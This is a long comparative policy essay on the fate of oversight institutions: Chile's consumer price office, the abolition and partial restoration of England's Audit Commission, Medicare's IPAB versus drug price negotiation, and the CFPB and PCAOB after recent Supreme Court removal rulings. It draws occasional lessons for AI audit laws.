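The military government wanted markets to set most prices, but it did not close DIRINCO, and at first it still used some of the old methods. On December 22, 1973, it issued a decree law to protect free competition. A second decree law issued that day allowed DIRINCO's director to place delegates in businesses that sold television sets, with the power to cancel contracts and fix prices.

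The more lasting change came in 1974, when Decree Law 280 made offences against consumers a matter for the criminal courts and left consumers to bring the cases. One reason, according to the preamble, which Guerrero Becar quotes, was that the government wanted the consumer himself to supervise compliance. A shopper overcharged for cooking oil now had to go to court, whereas previously an inspector would have fined the shop. In 1983 a new law turned most of these crimes into minor infractions, which local courts punished with fines, but the consumer still had to start the case.

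DIRINCO lost its powers to investigate, inspect and punish one by one. In 1990, shortly before leaving office, the military government turned what remained of it into the Servicio Nacional del Consumidor (SERNAC), the national consumer service. A single article replaced the old name with the new one throughout the 1960 decree. Guerrero Becar calls this little more than a change of name, because the real change had already happened.

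The organisation outlived several hostile governments, the last of them a dictatorship, because each found a use for it. By 1990 it survived mostly as an administrative body, since price control had ended and its inspectors could no longer punish shops. A 1997 consumer law confirmed SERNAC as mainly a source of studies and information, although it could also mediate disputes and sue when the general interest of consumers was at stake.

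Parliament restored the power to enter and inspect businesses in 2018. It had also voted to let SERNAC make rules and impose penalties, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck down those clauses. Guerrero Becar defends the result, arguing that a body with a duty to protect consumers cannot judge impartially between a consumer and a seller. The superintendency and DIRINCO had both been able to punish sellers directly. By his argument, the change of function that allowed the organisation to survive also became a reason to deny it that power.

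## The Audit Commission in England, its abolition and its replacement

Chile's price office lasted because successive governments found it useful. England's Audit Commission was useful too, but its work for Labour gave the next government a reason to abolish it. A Conservative minister had set it up in 1983, as its chairman, Michael O'Higgins, pointed out in a statement included in Health Policy Insight's *Who needs the Audit Commission?* (2010). Under Labour, after 1997, it became closely associated with national targets for councils. In August 2010 a new Conservative-led coalition announced that it would abolish the commission.

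The coalition abolished the Audit Commission, which chose councils' auditors and supervised their work, but councils still had a legal duty to have their accounts audited. Eight years after the Commission closed, only 1 per cent of councils and similar bodies had an audit opinion by the deadline.

### One body for local audit

The Local Government Finance Act 1982 created the Commission, which started work on April 1, 1983, according to the Law Gazette. It chose the auditor for each council, and later for local health bodies, so a council could not hire a friendly auditor or dismiss a severe one. It also wrote the auditors' code of practice and published studies comparing how well councils spent their money.

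The Audit Commission appointed auditors from private firms and from its own staff. By 2010 its in-house auditors made up the fifth largest audit practice in the country. If a firm withdrew or asked for too much money, the Commission could send its own auditors instead. The BBC's *Eric Pickles announces plans to scrap Audit Commission* put its total staff at 2,000, and Public Property UK's *Government axes Audit Commission* (2010) reported that the Commission was responsible for the audits of 11,000 bodies.

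The Commission's income came from audit fees, including a surcharge on audits by private firms. This insulated it from the annual budget, but the fees were paid by the councils under audit, which had an obvious reason to welcome a minister who promised cheaper audits.

### The minister's case

Eric Pickles, the Communities Secretary, announced the Audit Commission's abolition on August 13, 2010. In a news story, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission*, his department promised that this would save £50 million a year. Pickles argued that the Commission had become "the creature of the Whitehall state", judging services against central targets and reporting to ministers instead of serving local taxpayers. Councils would choose their own auditors in a competitive market, and residents would act as "armchair auditors" by checking what their council spent.

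Pickles also objected to the Commission's own spending. Earlier that year he had vetoed a proposed salary of £240,000 for its chief executive.

The complaint about targets had some substance. Travers (2010), in *Shock and awe as commission axed*, thought the Commission had taken some of the blame for the previous government's obsession with regulation and performance measures. But in June 2010 the Commission had already been told to scrap its comprehensive area assessments, which judged public services across a district. Ministers could evidently stop inspections they disliked without changing how auditors were appointed. The case for abolishing the Commission therefore had to rest mainly on cost and the expected benefits of a competitive market.

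The announcement surprised almost everyone, including the staff, who learned of it by email. Clive Betts, chair of the Commons local government committee, said the abolition was a move away from localism and would eventually cost councils money (Kaffash, 2010, *Audit Commission abolition will cost in the long term, says Betts*).

### Closing the Commission

Pickles planned to legislate within the parliamentary session and have the new system running for 2012-13. The Local Audit and Accountability Act received Royal Assent only on January 30, 2014, a date that MHCLG's *Local authority financial reporting and external audit* (2020) gives, and the Commission closed in 2015. (MHCLG is the local government ministry, which has changed its name several times.)

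Ministers began winding down the Commission before Parliament passed the Act abolishing it. In 2012 the audit work still done by the Commission's own staff went to private firms, and the government appointed a chairman, Jeremy Newman, to run the closedown and the remaining functions. Rejecting the Act would therefore have kept a Commission that no longer had its own audit practice.

A ministerial speech, *Local audit*, later credited the outsourcing alone with saving £250 million over five years. It put the total savings at £1.35 billion over ten years, or £135 million a year, nearly three times the original promise. The government made these estimates itself, before audit fees rose again.

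The National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023) describes who did the Commission's work after its abolition. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, took over the code of practice. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates company audit, inspected the audits of the largest local bodies. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a professional body, licensed auditors and reviewed the smaller audits. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company, appointed auditors and set fees for councils that joined its national scheme. The ministry kept general oversight of council finance, but no organisation was responsible for whether the whole system worked.

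From 2018-19 each council could choose its own auditor, which had been a central aim of the reform. By 2020-21 all but nine had opted into a scheme in which a national body, PSAA, chose for them.

### Ten years of results

The National Audit Office gives the share of audits finished on time up to 2021-22, and PSAA's *May 2026 audit opinion data* (2026) continues the series. The figures cover the bodies in PSAA's scheme.

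| Financial year | Deadline for audited accounts | Audit opinions delivered by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2015-16 | September 30, 2016 | 97% |
| 2016-17 | September 30, 2017 | 95% |
| 2017-18 | July 31, 2018 | 87% |
| 2018-19 | July 31, 2019 | 57% |
| 2019-20 | November 30, 2020 | 45% |
| 2020-21 | September 30, 2021 | 9% |
| 2021-22 | November 30, 2022 | 12% |
| 2022-23 | September 30, 2023 | 1% |
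| 2023-24 | February 28, 2025 | 90% |
| 2024-25 | February 27, 2026 | 92% |

Unfinished audits accumulated from year to year. The backlog grew from 632 outstanding opinions in November 2022 to a peak of 918 in September 2023, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Local Audit Backlog in England* (2025). At the end of May 2026, PSAA's figures for all years added up to 45 outstanding opinions.

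A late audit harms more than the council concerned. Councillors set the next budget without knowing whether the last accounts were right. The Ministry of Justice and the culture department published their 2021-22 accounts months late, partly because auditors had not finished checking the local funds that held some of their agencies' pension liabilities. In 2022, the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises government spending, called the audit opinions "shockingly late".

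### Accounts without assurance

The jump from 1 to 90 per cent reflects a change in the rules rather than a recovery. In the autumn of 2024 the new Labour government set backstop dates by regulation. Councils must publish audited accounts by these dates even if the auditor has not finished, in which case the auditor issues a disclaimed opinion, stating that there was not enough evidence to say whether the accounts are fair. The first backstop, on December 13, 2024, cleared the outstanding accounts for years up to 2022-23. Before this, a council whose audit was late could publish a notice explaining the delay, and auditors had no explicit statutory deadline.

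For 2024-25, PSAA (2026) counted 183 unmodified, or clean, opinions at the backstop, 40 per cent of the total. Auditors disclaimed 188 because of the backstop and qualified another 43, approving the accounts except for specified matters. The previous year was worse, with 217 opinions disclaimed at its backstop. Of the 31 late opinions that arrived over the following year, 26 were also disclaimers.

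One disclaimer tends to lead to another. Suppose a council reports that its reserves rose from £20 million to £22 million. An auditor can check this year's income and spending, but if nobody checked last year's accounts, she can't tell whether the council started with £20 million. She has to do extra work on the earlier years or disclaim again. The government therefore announced a five-year programme to rebuild assurance. A ministerial statement of December 2025 describes the programme and the limited capacity of audit firms (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

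Gaps in local audit affect the national accounts. Eichler (2026), in *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps*, reports that the National Audit Office disclaimed the Whole of Government Accounts for the third year running because it could not rely on the figures from English councils. The Whole of Government Accounts combine the accounts of more than 10,000 public organisations.

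The backstops were probably still the better option. Without them, firms would have spent years finishing audits of old accounts while the current ones became late too. But judging the system only by punctuality would make it seem to have almost fully recovered by 2025.

### Fees and a handful of firms

After the Commission's own audit work went to private firms, local audit depended on firms being willing to bid. Price counted for half the marks when PSAA awarded the contracts that began in 2018-19. Five firms held the work, and two of them had 70 per cent of it by value. The Public Accounts Committee warned that losing one firm could leave a serious gap in capacity.

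PSAA changed its approach in 2022, when it invited bids for the accounts of 2023-24 to 2027-28. It cut the weight given to price to 20 per cent, let firms apply before they had registered as local auditors, and offered newcomers smaller packages of work. The first round did not attract enough acceptable bids to cover all the work, so PSAA had to hold a second in August. Three firms entered the market and two left, bringing the total to six. The two largest now had 59 per cent of the market. PSAA had wanted no firm to hold more than 34 per cent, but the largest ended with 36.

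This modest improvement was expensive. PSAA told councils to expect fees to rise by 150 per cent, depending on the amount of work. The ministry had already pledged £60 million over four years to help with financial reporting and audit costs. Councils later became eligible for more money to rebuild assurance if they had published their audited accounts and paid their auditors, according to a July 2025 statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

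More money does not quickly produce more auditors. ICAEW registers key audit partners, the senior people who take the main decisions on an audit, only if they have specific experience of local government. Between spring 2021 and the start of 2023, 20 people joined the register but almost as many left, so the total rose only from 98 to 99. Most partners were over 50, and the committee spoke of a "missing generation".

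Some of the savings from abolition may therefore have been temporary. Councils paid less for several years, then much more, and many received no usable audit opinion in between. It is unclear whether they lost overall, because part of the later rise paid for work that the new standards would have required of the Commission too.

### How much the abolition explains

In the first two years after the Commission closed, at least 95 per cent of audits finished on time. But these audits were carried out under contracts made while the Commission still existed, so they are a poor test of the new arrangements.

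The ministry caused part of the next fall in punctuality. For 2017-18 it moved the deadline from September to July, cutting the time between draft and audited accounts from three months to two, and the share of audits finished on time fell to 87 per cent. Sir Tony Redmond's independent review, carried out at the government's invitation and published in 2020, recommended moving the date back to September. But the tighter deadline can't explain the fall to 57 per cent the following year, when auditors had the same two months, or the rate of only 12 per cent for 2021-22, when they had four.

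The fall in 2018-19 coincided with the first audits under PSAA's new contracts, so low fees and the change of system are plausible causes. At the same time, the Financial Reporting Council was pressing auditors to do more work to support their opinions, after several large companies had failed. Councils had also taken on more complicated and commercial activities, and the Public Accounts Committee found that the valuation of their property investments created audit work out of proportion to the risk. Both audit firms and council finance departments were short of experienced staff. The pandemic then delayed the accounts for 2019-20, but the National Audit Office concluded that it had only worsened existing problems.

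The National Audit Office's July 2026 press release, *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities*, attributes late audits to limited market capacity and the need to audit increasingly complex accounts to higher standards. It does not mention the abolition. If the Commission had survived, it would also have faced the complex accounts, the higher standards and the pandemic.

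Those causes are partly linked to the abolition, however. It was meant in part to make audits cheaper through competition, and outsourcing the Commission's audit work left the state with no local auditors of its own when firms ran short. The reform also put the largest council audits under a regulator that dealt mainly with companies, which may have led auditors to spend more time on property values that mattered little to local taxpayers. Comparing England with Scotland and Wales, which kept public audit bodies, would test the effect of abolition better than the English figures alone.

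The abolition most clearly affected the response to the decline. Redmond proposed a new office to buy audits, manage the contracts, write the code and regulate the auditors. The government refused to give all these functions to one organisation. It wanted PSAA to keep appointing auditors and chose the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, a planned successor to the Financial Reporting Council, to lead the system. In July 2021 the committee complained that the new authority would not open until 2023 at the earliest, and by May 2022 the date had slipped to 2024. Over the same period the share of audits completed on time fell from 45 to 9 per cent.

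On this evidence, the abolition was probably only one of several causes of the first delays, but a major reason they lasted. Within a year or two, a body that appointed the auditors, set their fees and wrote their code could have raised fees, simplified the required work or sent in its own staff. An AI audit law that relied on a few private firms would have the same weakness if no public body could step in.

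### The Local Audit Office

Parliament has now restored much of the system. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026 (Poole and De Nictolis, 2026, *The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*). It creates a Local Audit Office to oversee and coordinate local audit in England. The government named Bill Butler as its preferred chair in May, subject to a parliamentary hearing, and the Commons committee on local government endorsed him in June (Eichler, 2026, *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair*).

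The office opened on December 1, 2026. *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) describes it as an independent body that will appoint and oversee the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and set the standards they must meet. The Secretary of State can ask it to examine an authority whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate, and a summary of the findings will be public. It will take on its responsibilities in stages until April 2027. PSAA was still doing part of this work in the autumn, when it consulted councils on fees for the 2026-27 audits.

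This is close to what Redmond recommended six years earlier. It does not fully restore the Commission, which also ran a large audit practice and compared councils' performance. According to Ward Hadaway's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026 frequently asked questions*, the office will coordinate the audits of over 500 bodies, a small fraction of the Commission's 11,000. This is partly because town and parish councils and local health bodies have had separate arrangements since the break-up.

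The new office rests on a statute, as the Commission did. The need for a new law delayed the Commission's formal end by more than three years, but ministers dispersed the audit staff in the meantime. A government with a majority could also repeal the new office's statute, as Moe's theory predicts for a parliamentary system.

The new office's more pressing difficulty for now is the supply of auditors. The private firms' current contracts run until the 2027-28 accounts, and opening the office does not add to the number of experienced partners. A March 2026 statement on the UK Parliament website confirms that councils must publish their audited accounts for 2025-26 by January 31, 2027. That deadline falls before the office is due to have all its responsibilities.

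## Two attempts to limit US Medicare prices

In 2010 the US Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) to slow the growth of spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The board never had any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018. In 2022 Congress required Medicare to negotiate prices with drug companies, and the second Trump administration has since completed two rounds of negotiations. Democrats wrote both the 2010 and 2022 laws, and no Republican voted for the final version of either.

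### A board that waited for a trigger

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, provided for 15 full-time board members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who could serve up to two six-year terms. This design is insulation in Moe's sense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), the reasoning was that appointed experts with long terms could make the unpopular cuts that elected politicians avoid under pressure from lobbyists.

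The board had to propose cuts only when Medicare's spending per patient was growing faster than a target. Every year from 2013, the Chief Actuary of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, projected the average growth in this spending over the five years centered on the current one and compared it with the target. Until 2017 the target was the midpoint between general inflation and medical inflation, and from 2018 it was growth in GDP per head plus one percentage point. The board could not ration care, raise patients' premiums or reduce their benefits, so most of the cuts would have fallen on payments to doctors, insurers and other suppliers.

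The Health Secretary had to carry out the board's proposals from August 15 unless Congress had passed other cuts that saved at least as much, or had ended the automatic process. If the board submitted nothing, the Secretary had to write the proposal instead, so leaving the board's seats empty would not prevent the cuts.

The drafters also tried to bind later Congresses. The Senate could accept smaller cuts only by a three-fifths vote. Congress could end the automatic process quickly only through a joint resolution, which a member had to introduce by February 1, 2017, in wording the act prescribed. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Protecting Seniors Access to Medicare Act* (2017), the resolution would have needed a three-fifths vote in both houses.

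These protections were weaker than they looked. Each chamber of Congress controls its own procedure, even when a statute sets it, and the House set these rules aside by simple resolution at the start of 2013, 2015 and 2017. In the Senate, most bills need a three-fifths vote to end debate anyway. Congress could also abolish the board with an ordinary bill at any time.

### Why the seats stayed empty

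No president nominated anyone to the board, because projected Medicare spending growth never exceeded the target that would have required it to act. In 2017 the actuary put average growth in spending per patient at about 2.2 per cent a year for 2015 to 2019. The target was about 2.9 per cent, the midpoint between average general inflation (about 1.8 per cent) and medical inflation (about 3.9 per cent) over the same period. Official projections in 2016 had shown the board starting work in 2017, but a year later the expected date was 2021.

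Congress also cancelled the board's funding every year from 2012 to 2017, according to the committee. The act had given the board $15 million for 2012, rising with inflation in later years.

The committee's majority objected that unelected officials would meet in private and that nobody could challenge their decisions in court. It also argued that the ban on rationing meant little, because a deep enough cut in fees would lead doctors to stop treating Medicare patients, which was a reasonable worry. The act shielded hospitals and hospices from cuts for the first few years, so doctors expected to bear a disproportionate share. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Final government funding bill includes several ASA priorities* (2018) makes this complaint. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes the medical world's opposition as almost universal.

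A doctor challenged the board in *Coons v. Lew*, arguing that Congress had delegated too much of its power. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because any harm to him depended on events that might never happen, and in 2015 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The board's inactivity therefore prevented a ruling on its constitutionality, but it also left the board with no record of savings and no members or staff to defend it.

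By 2017 some Democrats also wanted to repeal the board. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden, introduced the "Protecting Medicare from Executive Action Act" to abolish it so that nobody could use it to undermine Medicare. The bill's title and date suggest that the change of administration was the reason. The board had no members, and a clause meant to keep the mechanism working in that situation would have let President Trump's Health Secretary write any cuts that were triggered.

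### Repeal and its official cost

The House voted 307 to 111 for repeal on November 2, 2017. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had just put the cost at $17.5 billion over ten years.

CBO reached a positive figure by treating the board as a one-sided bet: it would cut spending if growth exceeded the target and do nothing if growth fell below it. If growth were equally likely to end up one point above or one point below the target, it would be on target on average, but the expected saving would still be more than zero. Repeal would give up that saving. CBO's central projection alone implied savings of $15 billion, and allowing for this effect raised the figure to $17.5 billion.

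CBO called the estimate extremely uncertain. In 2015 it had estimated that the same repeal would cost $7.1 billion, and *Proposals Affecting Health Care Programs*, its analysis of Trump's budget for 2018, put the cost at $20 billion. Several members of Congress cited the cost in opposing repeal. In *CBO's “Extremely Uncertain” Score of IPAB Shouldn't Impede Repeal*, Brady (2017) wanted Congress to treat the estimate with scepticism. The National Taxpayers Union, the advocacy group that published the article, counted the cost as phantom spending because the trigger had never fired. That goes too far, since the actuary still expected it to fire in 2021.

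The repeal became part of the Bipartisan Budget Act, which passed the Senate by 71 to 28 and the House by 240 to 186, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump signed it on February 9, 2018. Reed Smith's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Other Health Policy and Payment Provisions* notes that the act also included more than $38 billion of savings elsewhere in health care. Because the final votes were on a large budget deal, the earlier vote of 307 to 111 is better evidence of how little support the board had left.

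### How Medicare bargains over a drug

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 requires the Health Secretary to negotiate prices for a new group of drugs every year, whether or not spending rises. CMS conducts the negotiations. KFF, a health policy research organisation, sets out the steps in *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation* (2026).

CMS starts with brand-name drugs that have no generic competitor on the market. A conventional drug must have been approved at least seven years earlier, and a biological drug, one made from living cells, at least eleven. The law excludes some drugs for rare diseases, drugs derived from blood plasma, drugs on which Medicare spends little and, until 2028, those of some small biotechnology firms. CMS ranks the rest by Medicare spending and selects those at the top.

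By June 1, CMS sends the company an offer. CMS starts from the price of other treatments for the same condition and raises or lowers it according to how well the drug works by comparison. It may then adjust the figure for production costs, public research funding, and whether the company has recovered its research spending. The company has 30 days to accept or make a counteroffer. After several months of meetings, CMS makes a final offer, and the company must answer by October 31.

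The price cannot exceed a legal ceiling. For a drug that patients take at home, the ceiling is either the average price that Medicare's insurers already pay after rebates or a percentage of the average price outside the federal government, whichever is lower. That percentage falls from 75 to 65 and then to 40 as a drug gets older. If wholesalers pay an average of $1,000 for a month's supply of a drug approved 17 years ago, Medicare's price can be at most $400, or less if insurers already pay less.

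A company that refuses to take part pays a daily excise tax on its sales of the drug. It can avoid the tax by withdrawing its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Fox Business' *Popular drugs added to Medicare price negotiation program* calls refusal financially unrealistic, and according to HealthDay's *Medicare to Negotiate Lower Prices for Botox and 14 Other Major Drugs* (2026), no company had pulled out of the negotiations by January 2026. The term "negotiation" therefore overstates the companies' freedom to bargain, although they do influence the price.

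Trulicity, Eli Lilly's diabetes drug, will have a negotiated price of $150 a month from 2028, 84 per cent below Medicare's 2025 gross cost of $965 for a month's supply. It was the most costly drug on the list CMS published in January 2026. Ozempic, a rival treatment, already had a negotiated price of $274 a month from the previous round, according to Healthcare Dive. CMS may use an earlier negotiated price as its starting point, so if it treated Ozempic as the alternative, its first calculation for Trulicity began at $274 or less.

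Medicare will save less than 84 per cent, because Lilly and other companies already pay rebates that the gross cost leaves out. The listed discounts on all 13 drugs in that round would come to about $14 billion a year, but CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* puts the saving after rebates at $9.2 billion. A patient whose insurance charges her a quarter of the price will pay $37.50 a month instead of $241, while one who pays a flat fee may pay the same as before.

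### Three rounds under two presidents

The Biden administration completed the first round in August 2024. It published its explanations of the prices before Trump took office, sooner than the law required, as Avalere Health's *Three Takeaways from the CMS MFP Justifications for IPAY 2026* points out. Trump's officials ran the next two rounds. The savings in the table are CMS's own estimates of what Medicare would have saved if the new prices had applied in an earlier year.

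| Prices apply from | President during the negotiations | Drugs with a negotiated price | Estimated annual saving after rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Biden | 10 | $6 billion (22%) |
| January 2027 | Mostly Trump | 15 | $12 billion (44%) |
| January 2028 | Trump | 13 | $9.2 billion (45%) |

The second round saves $8.5 billion and the third $5.5 billion on a broader count that includes discounts companies already owed under other parts of the drug benefit.

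CMS announced the third set of prices on November 23, 2026, a week before the deadline. It had selected 15 new drugs and reopened the price of one from the second round, Tradjenta. Two of the new drugs dropped out because they now had competitors, and a court order removed Botox. CMS and the companies agreed on prices for nine of the remaining 13 drugs during bargaining. Five of those prices were ones the company had proposed. For the other four drugs, the companies accepted CMS's final offer.

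The consultancy Simon-Kucher found that the process changed little between the first two rounds despite the change of president. Trump's officials claimed the programme as their own. CMS (2025) attributed the second-round savings to the administration's "aggressive push for lower prices", and Trump announced the price of Ozempic early, in the Oval Office. In June 2026 CMS proposed the permanent regulations that the statute required for later rounds. Hogan Lovells' *CMS issues first proposed rule for the IRA's drug price negotiation program* (2026) reports that the draft would make it harder to treat a combination of ingredients as a separate drug. KFF had described such combinations as a way companies might avoid or delay selection.

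Congress narrowed the programme, however. A 2025 budget law extended the exclusion for rare-disease drugs to those that treat several rare diseases. It also delayed the start of the seven- or eleven-year waiting period for drugs that begin as rare-disease treatments and later win approval for common diseases. The change probably kept two cancer drugs, Keytruda and Opdivo, out of the third round. Medicare and its patients spent $7.6 billion on the pair in 2023. CBO expects the two changes to cost the government $8.8 billion over ten years.

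### The manufacturers' case

Drug companies have challenged the programme in court with limited success. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2026, according to *Medicare announces lower prices for 13 drugs* (Stieber, 2026). In October, though, a district judge ruled for AbbVie, the maker of Botox, because Botox falls under the exclusion for plasma products. The ruling affects only Botox, which has no negotiated price while the order stands. The case continues.

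The companies' more important argument is that the price limits discourage investment in new drugs. Most candidate drugs fail, so the few that succeed have to cover the costs of the rest, and those few are the ones the programme selects, because it chooses the drugs Medicare spends most on. Even if CMS finds that a successful drug has long since repaid its own research costs, an investor deciding whether to back ten new candidates cares about what the one success will earn, including in its later years, when the price ceiling is lowest. The different waiting periods may also steer research towards biological drugs, which get four more years at full price than ordinary pills.

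The law partly addresses this by leaving new drugs alone for years, exempting many treatments for rare diseases and covering only Medicare's purchases. No company has withdrawn, which suggests that selling at the negotiated price is still worthwhile. But this is little evidence about investment, because those companies had already developed the drugs. The loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the medicines that companies decide not to develop, and a government that values lower prices today may give it too little weight.

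### Why the drug programme has lasted longer

The cost of repeal is at most a partial explanation, because it makes repeal harder without preventing it. Under congressional budget rules, repealing a law that saves money counts as new spending, and members who want to limit the deficit may have to find the money elsewhere. Congress repealed IPAB even though doing so cost $17.5 billion over a decade. Ending drug negotiations would be far more expensive, and the savings are less speculative. The three rounds together save roughly $20 billion to $27 billion a year on CMS's estimates, although these refer to different years. But Congress still gave up $8.8 billion to narrow the programme, which suggests that a budget estimate offers less protection against a series of smaller exemptions. An AI audit law that saved the government no money would not have this protection.

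Medicare's drug negotiators also work inside an existing agency, so the programme did not depend on 15 nominations. This mattered less legally than one might expect, because the Health Secretary could have done IPAB's work. It probably mattered more politically, because IPAB had its own budget for Congress to cancel, and opponents could campaign against an unelected board without attacking the agency that pays Medicare's bills.

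Both laws used mandatory wording, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference. IPAB's duties depended on a forecast, whereas CMS must publish a list of drugs by February 1 and prices by November 30 every year. An administration unwilling to negotiate would have to miss a public deadline. It could still meet every deadline and bargain badly, since the law sets a maximum price but no minimum discount below it. Manatt's *CMS obtains meaningful discounts for IPAY 2027 selected drugs* estimates that prices in the second round were on average about 28 per cent below the ceilings. Trump's officials evidently did more than the minimum, and the wording of the law does not explain why.

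Timing helped the drug programme, which had already produced ten agreed prices when Trump returned to office in January 2025, though patients would not pay them for another year. IPAB had produced nothing in eight years. Colorado's AI Act was vulnerable in the same way, and the state replaced it before it took effect.

Drug negotiation's savings for patients are more visible than IPAB's would have been, but most patients save little. When Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, CBO's forecast of IPAB's savings worked out at about $60 a year per Medicare patient, in lower spending that few patients would have noticed. In the third round of drug negotiations, the 1.4 million patients who take the drugs at home will save $69 million, or about $50 each. Money Talks News' *Dr. Oz Says Millions of Seniors Leave the Pharmacy Empty-Handed* explains that an annual limit on what patients pay already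 protects those with the highest bills. People who receive their drugs at a clinic will save about $3,300 each on average, but there are only 120,000 of them, and many have other insurance that covers their share. Still, a president can announce that a well-known drug will cost $150 instead of $965, while a small reduction in the growth of doctors' fees would have given him no comparable price cut to announce.

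IPAB threatened doctors and other providers, who work in every congressional district, while drug negotiations directly hurt a few large manufacturers. The providers won outright repeal and the manufacturers have so far won exemptions, even though concentrated interests are usually easier to organise.

Early results that a new president could claim credit for, together with fixed annual deadlines, explain the contrast between the two attempts better than the budget cost does. But Trump also wanted lower drug prices for his own reasons, and was pursuing a separate policy of matching the prices paid abroad. The negotiation programme has survived its creators' loss of power, but it has not yet faced a president who wanted to end it.

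## Two US financial inspectorates after the 2024 election

Unlike Medicare's price negotiators so far, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has faced a president who wanted to close it. Donald Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, also wanted to close it, and he ran it for almost a year and a half. The Bureau still has its legal powers, but it began only one enforcement case between April 2025 and October 2026. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, came closer to formal abolition when the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to end it. It survived with new leaders and nine-tenths of its budget.

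Congress created the Board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which passed almost unanimously after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It created the Bureau through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which passed after the financial crash with only a handful of Republican votes.

### What the inspectors do

The Bureau examines banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage companies, payday lenders and some other nonbank firms. Examiners first ask for the firm's policies, complaint records and account data. They then interview staff and follow a sample of accounts through the firm's systems. To check overdraft fees, an examiner might take a few hundred accounts and work out whether each customer lacked the money when the bank charged the fee. The firm receives the findings in confidence, with a list of "matters requiring attention". Serious cases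 go to the Bureau's enforcement lawyers, who can seek refunds and fines.

The Board's inspectors check auditors' work and do not audit companies themselves. They visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. They pick some finished audits, mostly risky ones, and read the working papers on the hardest parts. If a retailer reported $800 million of inventory, an inspector would ask which warehouses the auditor visited, how many items she counted and what she did when the count didn't match the company's records. The Board publishes a report on each firm without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

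The Board reported at least one serious failing in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to choose audits that are more likely to have problems. The Board can also fine auditors, and in 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

### Protection at the founding

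Each founding law insulated the body it created. The Bureau has a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could originally dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Federal Reserve, the central bank, funds the Bureau. The Fed must transfer the amount the director says the Bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap originally set at 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

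The Board is legally a private non-profit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, appoints its five members for five-year terms and could originally remove them only for good cause. Listed companies and brokers fund the Board through an annual fee, and the SEC approves the fee and the budget.

Congress cancelled the money for Medicare's payment advisory board year after year, but it could not do that to either of these bodies, because neither depends on a yearly vote for its funding. However, the law let the director decide the size of the Bureau's transfer and the SEC decide the size of the Board's budget, which left both bodies with little protection from hostile appointees.

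### What the courts left

The Board first lost the limits on dismissing its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a small accounting firm that the Board had criticised challenged the Board's existence. SEC commissioners could dismiss Board members only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could dismiss commissioners only for cause. It held by five votes to four that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The Court struck down the Board members' protection and left the rest of the law in place, so the SEC could dismiss them at will. In 2021, an SEC under Democratic leadership removed the Board's Republican-era chairman.

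*Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) also struck down the limit on the president's power to remove the Bureau's director, again by five to four. The majority objected that one person held such wide powers without answering to any elected official or even depending on Congress for money. Joe Biden was the first president to benefit, replacing Trump's director in January 2021. Trump dismissed Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025. Without the limit on removal, the Bureau was easier to take over than a commission with staggered terms, because a president could replace its entire leadership with one dismissal instead of several.

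The 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* still protected commissions until June 29, 2026. That day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and overruled what remained of the precedent. Trump had fired her because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The justices reasoned that an agency that makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them uses the president's executive power, so he must be able to remove the people who run it.

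The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's distinct history. The three dissenters asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt, and argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

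SEC commissioners presumably lost their protection from dismissal too, which gives the president influence over the Board through the SEC. This may weaken the argument that defeated the Board in 2010, because if the president can dismiss the commissioners at will, a limit on their power to dismiss Board members would be only one layer of protection. It is unclear whether Congress could restore that limit, because the 2026 ruling left open what protection officers below the top of an agency may have.

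The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to restrain a president, such as requiring a quorum, a supermajority vote or the Senate's consent to appointments. These could stop a president from turning a commission against its original purpose, but none would make the commission inspect anyone, and a quorum rule would even help a president who wanted to stop inspections.

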